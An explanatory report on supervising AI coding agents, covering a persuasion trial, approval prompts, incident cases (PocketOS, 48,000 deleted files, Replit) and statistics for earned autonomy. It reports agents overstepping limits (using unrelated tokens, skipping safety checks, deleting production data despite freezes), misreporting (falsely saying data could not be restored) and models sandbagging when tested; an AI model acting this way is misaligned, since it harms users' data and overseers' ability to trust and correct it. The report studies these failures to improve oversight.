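People may follow an agent's lead even when they have time to think and only a few decisions to make. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, examined this question. The participants were 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. They used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory program had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending it.

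The analysis required four choices, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

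The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

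The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned to the agent alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the work. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, which may have made them more willing to accept advice. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

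The trial therefore doesn't measure whether people notice danger, but it does show that people don't always judge independently, even without a stream of prompts. A developer who reviews a plan usually sees only the agent's case for it. To prevent this kind of persuasion, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer, but human reviewers normally see them.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks users can achieve some of this themselves by giving the agent standing instructions to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

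### Fewer and weightier questions

This evidence is a stronger case against frequent prompts than against human approval in general. Most prompts show a raw one-line command, which gives users the least information, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026); plans and diffs give them more. The high rejection rate for plans and the low click-through rate for malware warnings suggest that people can respond to a question when it seems worth answering. Giri and Raina similarly write of Kiro that prompts "only add value when the decision is real".

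Products can ask fewer questions by letting low-risk actions through, which gives developers more time to read the questions that remain. The same paper on agent security cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommended in August 2026 that agents carry out low-consequence or easily reversible actions without asking, and that people review high-consequence or irreversible ones. Digital Applied, which reports the recommendation, says most teams instead choose one approach for a whole session.

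But asking less often may not be enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even before they had answered many prompts, so the prompts probably need to improve too. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Before `git reset --hard`, for example, a prompt could list the files whose uncommitted changes would be lost.

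*Shall We Approve?* describes a way to get this information. Its system runs each command once in a container, records what the command does, and restores the container to its earlier state if the reviewer blocks the action. This can recover deleted files, but it can't recall a message that the command has already sent.

An average catch rate also doesn't show how well people do when they read every request carefully. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for these people. Although the company argues against routine approval, in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

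Developers can also oversee an agent by watching it work and interrupting it, which experienced Claude Code users do more often than beginners. This works best when mistakes develop slowly. Several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying inside the allowed folders. Someone following the work can notice this even if each request looks reasonable on its own.

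A command can delete a database before a developer watching the agent has time to interrupt it, and watching a usually reliable agent is the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Developers who supervise by watching still need an approval prompt, or some other barrier, before any action they can't undo.

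## What has gone wrong when agents acted without approval?

Coding agents have deleted production databases, months of work and family photos. But public accounts often omit whether approval prompts were turned on, and in the best-known cases the damage also depended on a credential with too many permissions or a backup stored in the wrong place.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and its engineers have published several examples adapted from it. They distinguish four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

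The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic notes that such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

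The second cause is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.

Misunderstanding and overreach can be hard to tell apart. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic does not sort its examples by cause, but it blames overeagerness for a similar incident in which the agent did delete remote branches. It also blames overeagerness for two other incidents, in which one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal cluster and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

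The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is a model pursuing its own goal. None of the published examples involves either. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. In September it described Claude's actions in several cybersecurity incidents as misaligned, but added that the models had never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises.

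A record of reliable work is some evidence that an agent won't overreach or make careless mistakes, at least on similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the agent will resist prompt injection, because an agent that has only read trustworthy material has never encountered an attack. It also can't rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only while people are checking.

### The PocketOS database

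PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. One request to Railway then deleted the company's production data in nine seconds.

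Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to one kind of operation. Railway also stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the outage lasted 30 hours and PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

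Railway's chief executive replied to Crane on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab later explained on the company's blog that Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but that deletions requested directly through its API, like the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing how finely customers can limit a token's permissions. Crane reports no reply from Cursor.

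#### Which credential did the agent use?

*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives a different version of the story, in which the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, used it to delete the database, and then looked for the backups and deleted those too.

This version is almost certainly wrong. Crane reproduces the command, which went to Railway with a Railway token. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it on Railway's interface, and Railway had little reason to invent an account that exposed a weakness in its own product. Smith's article appeared more than four months later and is based on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells tools for managing such credentials.

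The agent looks worse in Smith's version, where it set out to destroy the backups, than in Crane's, where it made one bad deletion and the backups disappeared because of where Railway kept them.

#### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them.

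If this is accurate, the incident combines overeagerness with an honest mistake. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot. When asked why it did something, a model gives a plausible explanation that may not describe what led to the action. The command and Railway's account are better evidence than the chatbot's "confession".

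Crane describes the model, the project's safety rules and the token in detail, but not Cursor's approval setting. The agent may have been in "Run Everything" mode, an allow-rule may have covered the command, or someone may have approved it without reading it closely.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, running on Windows, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a working project that analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test repairs in the copies, and leave the live project alone. The first ten of the 11 repair tasks went smoothly.

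*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent whose last task was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy in which it tested its repairs. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

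According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the rest were the developer's work. The agent then wrote to the developer, Craig, telling him to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

The deletions also included files in the `.git` folder, which stores a project's version history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Craig acknowledged having no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and many of the more than 1,400 replies on Reddit criticized him for this.

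Of the four causes, this looks most like an honest mistake. The agent had a good reason to delete the mirror but misjudged what the deletion would affect. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA mentions the approval setting or any response from Anthropic. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows.

### Replit and the code freeze

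In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out the coding agent from Replit, a browser-based service for building and hosting applications. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. By his account, it still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

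The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He said Replit was still working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything, so Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction that no setting enforced.

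In all three cases the agent had instructions that should have prevented the loss or at least made it stop and ask. Crane's project had safety rules, Craig had told the agent to leave the live files alone, and Lemkin had declared a freeze.

### What would have prevented the losses?

| Case | Approval prompt | Longer track record | Narrower access | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Possibly | Probably not | Yes, a token limited to web domains | Would have shortened the outage |
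| 48,000 files | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, no write access to the live project | Would have saved most of the work |
| Replit | Possibly | Unclear | Yes, no access to the production database | Rollback restored the data |

An approval prompt would have been more likely to help at PocketOS than in the other incidents, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged to staging might have approved it. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved commands that were more clearly dangerous than this one.

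Craig would have had a harder decision. The approval prompt would have been for a cleanup script on a folder he wanted rebuilt, and he would have had to notice how the script handled junctions. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a similar problem with a deletion command that had faulty quotation marks. One reply recommends making Cursor ask before every shell command, but notes that the faulty command can look fine.

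Craig's ten successful tasks were weak evidence that the agent was reliable. An agent that ruined one task in ten would still complete ten in a row about 35% of the time. The earlier tasks may also never have required the agent to delete a folder full of junctions. If so, even a much longer record of the same work would have missed the problem. At PocketOS, the danger came from a token whose power Crane did not know about, and no record of good coding would have revealed it.

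The model can also change during a session. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic safety measure had switched the session to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed to it. Any trust the developer had built in the first model would not necessarily have applied to the second.

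Narrower access would have worked in all three cases, regardless of the agent's reasons or how closely anyone was watching. But it requires someone to know what the agent can reach. Crane thought he had stored a harmless token, and Craig probably didn't think of the mirror as a route into his live files. A sandbox that blocks everything the developer has not specifically allowed reduces the risk from access the developer overlooks.

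Backups largely determine how much damage a deletion does. PocketOS's backups were on the deleted volume and Craig's version history was in the deleted project, so in both cases one action destroyed the data and the means of restoring it. Recovery software is a poor substitute for a backup. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes a heritage project that lost files when Claude Code ran a deletion script. Recovery tools could list the file names, but the drive had already erased the contents.

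Nor can a backup recall a password or customer record that an agent has sent to someone else.

### Cases in which the setting is known

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported running Codex in Full Access mode, which lets it work outside the project folder without asking. The project suddenly appeared empty, and files were also missing from the desktop and other projects. The user had noticed no command or warning beforehand. Codex's default sandbox is designed to prevent this kind of damage.

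Losses also occur when the user has given only limited permission. Docker describes a case in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, asked a user named Davidov whether it could delete temporary Office files. He agreed, but its command deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, bypassing the Trash. He got them back only because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

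Restrictive modes can fail too. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode.

### The limits of case reports

These cases can't show how often agents cause serious losses, because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also don't show how much full autonomy adds to the risk. Measuring that would require comparing loss rates for similar work with approval on and off, and in the PocketOS and 48,000-file cases it isn't even known whether approval was on.

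Public reports also probably overrepresent sudden deletions and underrepresent quiet data leaks. According to Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds*, the PocketOS story went viral on X. Smith's article describes a leak that never made headlines. Someone asked an agent to create a sample database for testing, and it found a login key, copied real personal data from a remote server and put it where the whole team could see it. Nothing stopped working, so the people affected might never have found out.

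Several articles about one incident may also rest on a single account. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both draw on TechRadar's reporting, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on Craig's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed how many files Craig lost. The PocketOS incident is better documented because Railway confirmed the main facts, but the coverage still contains errors. Mallett, for instance, wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor.

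Users sometimes blame an agent for damage that another program caused. One developer reported that Claude Code kept discarding uncommitted changes to a project, then discovered that the cause was a tool they had built and left running.

Case reports are mainly useful for explaining how losses happen. A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a token grants too much access or that a backup is in the wrong place. Estimating how often agents cause harm requires other evidence, such as reviews of flagged sessions and controlled tests of prompt injection. These reviews and tests are also the main evidence on whether automatic reviewers work.

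## Why should an agent earn its autonomy, and how long a record would that take?

Developers who start using an agent don't know how often it will do something harmful in their projects, so earned autonomy begins with supervision. How long it should last depends mostly on what a mistake would cost. In a simple model, dropping the approval prompt is justified after about 15 harmless actions if a mistake would cost $10, and after about 14,700 if it would cost $10,000.

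### The argument

Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive from 2021 to 2025, compares a coding agent to a new team member. Few managers would let someone make an important project decision on their first day, but they allow more as the person's skill and judgment become clear. Dohmke thinks agents should gain autonomy the same way. An agent might begin by suggesting small corrections, then merge safe changes without review, and eventually carry out larger improvements it has identified itself.

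Behind the analogy is an argument in four steps:

1. At the start, nobody knows how often the agent will cause harm in this kind of work.
2. Some harm is irreversible, so the developer can't rely on correcting mistakes afterwards.
3. Supervised work provides evidence about the agent while a person can still stop its mistakes.
4. The developer should therefore give the agent more freedom as good evidence accumulates, and less when it fails.

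Dohmke wants evidence that an agent is competent, which includes being consistent, and aligned, by which he means that it works towards the team's current goals. A competent agent may still create extra work if it starts rewriting a slow function while the team is fixing bugs before a release. Dohmke also told ITPro in *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke thinks there's still a place for junior developers* that he dislikes the word "autonomous" because people still assign agents their tasks.

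*Earned, Not Configured*, an essay on agents in companies, points out that companies put new employees on probation but often fix an agent's permissions on the day they install it. The agent then produces thousands of data points about its reliability, but nobody uses them to revise its permissions. The essay proposes that company policy limit the agent's autonomy for each kind of action, based on how hard the action is to undo, and that the agent's record determine how much autonomy it gets within that limit.

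The ceiling is an important addition to the employee analogy. Without it, a few good months could lead a company to hand over decisions it should never delegate because a single mistake would do too much damage.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes an agent system for scientific computing, applies the same principle under the heading "Autonomy must follow evidence". The agent can read data and edit files in the user's own workflow folders without approval, but it needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a workflow for execution. The developers want evidence that it can reliably resubmit repaired workflows without human correction before they let it do so unattended, and they collect records of failures and feedback to provide that evidence.

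The argument depends most on its third step. Supervised work has to show how the agent would behave without supervision, and the supervisor has to notice when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command, which is reason to doubt that supervisors will notice.

### Levels of autonomy and autonomy certificates

An agent can gain freedom gradually only if there are settings between full supervision and none. Engineers have long used scales to define such levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. The scale of driving automation for cars is a better-known example.

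For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
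| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch and shut it down |

A coding agent in full-autonomy mode comes close to level 5, but the developer can usually still interrupt it and give it new instructions. In manual mode it is closest to level 4, with a long list of actions that need consent. Feng and colleagues worry that level 4 approval may turn into "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave open how to keep users engaged.

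One approach is to treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a weaker one can work unattended on a simple task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises with capability. Separating the two suits earned autonomy better, because people can keep a capable agent at a low level of autonomy until they know how it behaves.

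Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. A sandbox similarly reduces a coding agent's agency.

To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The agent's developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will not exceed a given level. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent's tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

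A certificate of this kind would show that a level 3 agent consults its user, but not that its work is safe at level 3, so it would not show that the agent had earned its level. The proposed test for measuring an agent's level has a related problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person gives it more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The level therefore depends on ability after all, and an agent that completes its tasks but sometimes damages other files could qualify for level 5 unless the scoring also counts the damage.

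Other proposals tie an agent's level of autonomy to evidence of its reliability. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, though it presents this as a design rule and does not derive the numbers. *Soei* (2026) sets separate evidence requirements for five levels of coding agent and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse.

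Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification would justify it. He also notes that engineers may change levels several times within one task. Judging autonomy by task is a better starting point than setting a single level for the whole agent, because a coding agent may edit a comment one minute and change a database the next.

### When is an approval prompt worth its cost?

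A simple model can show how much evidence each kind of action would need. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate of how dangerous real agents are. Asking the user is worthwhile when the loss that a prompt can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of answering it:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the reviewer's catch rate, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of asking. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and each prompt takes ten seconds, *c* is about $0.28. The model uses 0.136 for *d*, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

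If one action in 5,000 is harmful, asking for approval is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than about $10,200. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be about $1,400. When reviewing is poor, prompts therefore cost more than they save for many actions that a careful person should check.

The ten-second estimate may also be too low. If each prompt breaks the developer's concentration for five minutes, *c* rises to $8.33 and the threshold to about $306,000. An overnight agent that waits until morning for an answer could lose several hours of working time.

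The loss can also be higher than it first appears. For the deleted PocketOS database, *L* would have to include the trouble caused to the car rental companies and their customers, not just the cost of restoring the data. Some losses, such as a leak of medical records, are hard to price. The model also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action. Such refusals would add to the cost of asking.

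### How long a clean record has to be

The developer doesn't know *p*, but the agent's record limits how high it could plausibly be. If each action independently has the same chance *p* of being harmful, the probability of *n* harmless actions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is high, a long clean record is very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5% of the time:

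(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without one can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1%.

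An approval prompt stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below *c*/(*dL*). If the developer wants the upper bound of 3/*n* to be below this threshold, the agent needs a clean record of at least:

*n* = 3*dL*/*c*

| Loss from a harmful action | Chance of harm below which asking isn't worthwhile | Clean actions needed | Time spent answering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 5 | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
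| $100 | 1 in 49 | 147 | 25 minutes |
| $1,000 | 1 in 490 | 1,470 | 4 hours |
| $10,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 14,700 | 41 hours |

A $10 loss might be a bad edit that takes six minutes to redo. The agent could earn the right to make such edits within its first hour. The figure of 15 is rough because Eypasch and colleagues give the rule only for samples above 30, but the exact formula gives 14. At 100 prompts a day, an agent would need 147 working days, or about seven months, to build the record for a $10,000 loss, and its developer might well have switched to a newer model by then.

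A single harmful action would raise the upper bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* and lengthen the required record from 14,700 actions to about 23,200.

The results support treating different actions differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes a similar position, though without this calculation. It proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks, and adapting permissions to the risk in areas such as healthcare.

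Counterintuitively, the formula requires a shorter record when the reviewer is worse. If the catch rate fell to 5%, the agent would need only 5,400 clean actions before it could skip prompts for actions that risk a $10,000 loss. The agent would be no safer, but the prompts would catch too few problems to be worth answering. The formula measures only whether a prompt is worthwhile. The action may still be unsafe without one, and another kind of protection may be justified.

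#### Is the upper bound too cautious?

The 95% bound is deliberately pessimistic, so relying on it can lead to poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that such bounds can backfire in further calculations and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Here, an exaggerated *p* means that developers keep answering prompts after doing so has stopped being worthwhile.

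The alternative is to start with a belief about *p* and update it with each action. Someone who starts by considering every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely would, after *n* clean actions, estimate a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next one is harmful. For a $10,000 loss, asking would then stop being worthwhile after about 4,900 clean actions instead of 14,700.

Even that starting point is pessimistic, since it implies a 50% chance that the first action is harmful. A developer with good evidence from elsewhere that the model is careful could reasonably ask for a shorter record, while one who has read about the deletion of 48,000 files might want a longer record for scripts that delete folders.

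#### Why rare harms need such long records

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models. To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, with a 5% risk of being wrong, a test needs 299 results with no harm. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is enough.

For rarer harms, a test of that size provides little information. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to cause harm once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. After 520 clean results, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Such a record barely helps developers tell a risky agent from one half as likely to cause harm, though many would find it reassuring.

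Kaur still sees value in clean results. For judging whether harm occurs in 1% or 0.5% of cases, 520 clean results are stronger evidence than a single harmful one would be. Frequent errors, such as overwriting the wrong file, will show up quickly, but a rare destructive command may not appear in any record that one developer could collect.

Makers of self-driving cars have faced the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, while statistical studies still drew "sobering conclusions" about how hard it would be to show that such cars were safe enough.

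### When a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that every action is a separate test with the same chance of harm. Kaur adds that a test has to resemble actual use, and that good results must reflect more than success on the particular cases tested. A coding agent's record can fail to meet each of these conditions.

#### Actions in a session depend on each other

If an agent wrongly believes that a folder contains only copies, every later action in that folder may rest on the same mistake. Likewise, 50 harmless actions in one session may all depend on a single correct reading of the project, and so be closer to one test than to 50. Counting sessions instead of actions would be safer, but 14,700 independent sessions would take one developer many years.

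*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem for safety-critical software such as nuclear plant control systems. Failures often come in clusters, for instance because one error corrupts the program's internal state and makes the next more likely. An assessor may therefore doubt that the runs are independent but not know how strongly they are correlated.

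Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's earlier beliefs and found that a long clean record can eventually reduce it. A long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable, but it can also come from software that fails often overall, if its successes and failures come in long streaks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* found the same pattern, in which the cautious estimate of confidence rose slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. But when tests were assumed to be independent, confidence kept rising towards certainty.

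These are worst-case results, so they are not a reason to prefer an agent that has failed a few times. But they show that more of the same evidence may not help. Work across sessions with different starting conditions is more informative than a long streak in one session.

#### A new model or project changes the risk

A record also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates this loss for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's numerical example, if an assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous than winter ones, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

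The ratio depends on their assumptions and would be different for coding agents. Still, the example is a favorable case for relying on the old record, because the car's software stayed the same and the new conditions were probably easier. Extra winter driving also added less and less confidence. A developer who moves an agent from a test project to a production system has less reason to expect that the old record applies. Replacing the model changes what produced the record, so how much trust should carry over is a separate question.

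#### Attackers can wait

A clean record can't limit the harm from an attacker who waits until people have stopped checking, as Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

#### Supervision affects what the agent does

A supervised record measures the agent and its supervisor together. When a developer refuses a command or corrects a misunderstanding, the agent's later actions may improve. Without that correction, simple errors can build on one another over many steps, as Feng and colleagues note. The harm rate could therefore be higher once the approval prompts are gone than it was in the record, even if the model doesn't tend to behave differently when nobody is watching.

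It might have that tendency too. Kaur cites research which found that models can deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being tested. An agent that behaved well only under supervision would build the same record as a reliable one. Checking unsupervised work afterwards would help to tell them apart. The developer could do this safely by letting the agent work without permission prompts in an environment where mistakes would do little harm.

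### An inattentive approval is weak evidence

The figure of 14,700 depends on another generous assumption, that somebody eventually notices every harmful action. Approval alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a command is harmful. They always approve harmless commands and catch 13.6% of harmful ones. If they approve the command, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is harmful as:

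(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87%

The approval lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.87%. Approval by a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful commands would lower it to about 0.1%, but the two approvals look identical in the agent's history.

The catch rate could be higher than 13.6%. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from 40,000 plays of a game in which people judge an agent's commands. The players' catch rate of two in three would reduce the 1% risk to about 0.34%. But the players knew to look for dangerous commands, so they probably paid more attention than a developer in the middle of a project would. Even in the game, some prompts didn't give players enough context to judge the risk.

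Weak reviewing also lengthens the record an agent needs. If the only harmful actions that come to light are the ones the reviewer refuses, the chance of seeing a problem in any one action is *p* × *d*. The upper bound on *p* after *n* approvals is therefore 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. When this goes into the test of whether a prompt is worthwhile, the catch rate cancels out:

*n* = 3*L*/*c*

For a $10,000 loss, the required record is 108,000 approvals. This number doesn't depend on who does the reviewing, because a poor reviewer makes each prompt less useful and each approval weaker evidence by the same proportion. Answering 108,000 prompts would take 300 hours and cost $30,000, three times the loss the developer wanted to avoid. The number of approvals is also slightly above the 100,000 trials Kaur gives as an example of the practical limit for a safety test. For a $10 loss, the required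 record grows from 15 actions to 108.

The real requirement is probably between 14,700 and 108,000, depending on the kind of harm the action could cause. Leaks are less likely to be noticed than deletions, so a long period with no known incidents is weaker evidence that no leaks occurred.

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical trials, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. A count of approved actions gives the number of actions, but not how carefully anyone checked them or over what period.

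Any scheme that treats approvals as proof of reliability has a serious weakness, because a developer may be approving by habit. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), for example, describes a coding agent that stops asking before an action once the developer has approved enough similar ones. Such an agent may gain permission to act alone because the developer wasn't paying attention.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a design in which an agent gains autonomy in a skill partly because people correct its work less often. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and sometimes inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

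Inserting errors would let developers measure *d* instead of guessing it. It would also make the rest of the record more useful, because 1,000 approvals are much stronger evidence from someone who catches most of the inserted errors than from someone who catches few. Developers can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention, by comparing a folder before and after a task or checking a log for network connections that the task didn't require.

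### Objections to earned autonomy

#### An agent has no career to lose

An employee's record is only one reason companies trust them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that professional duties, supervision and the threat of losing a job or being sued also restrain people. Employees may also hold back from something they have permission to do because the circumstances are unusual. Shajari argues that companies can't assume an agent will show the same judgment, and that agents don't respond to career incentives or penalties as people do.

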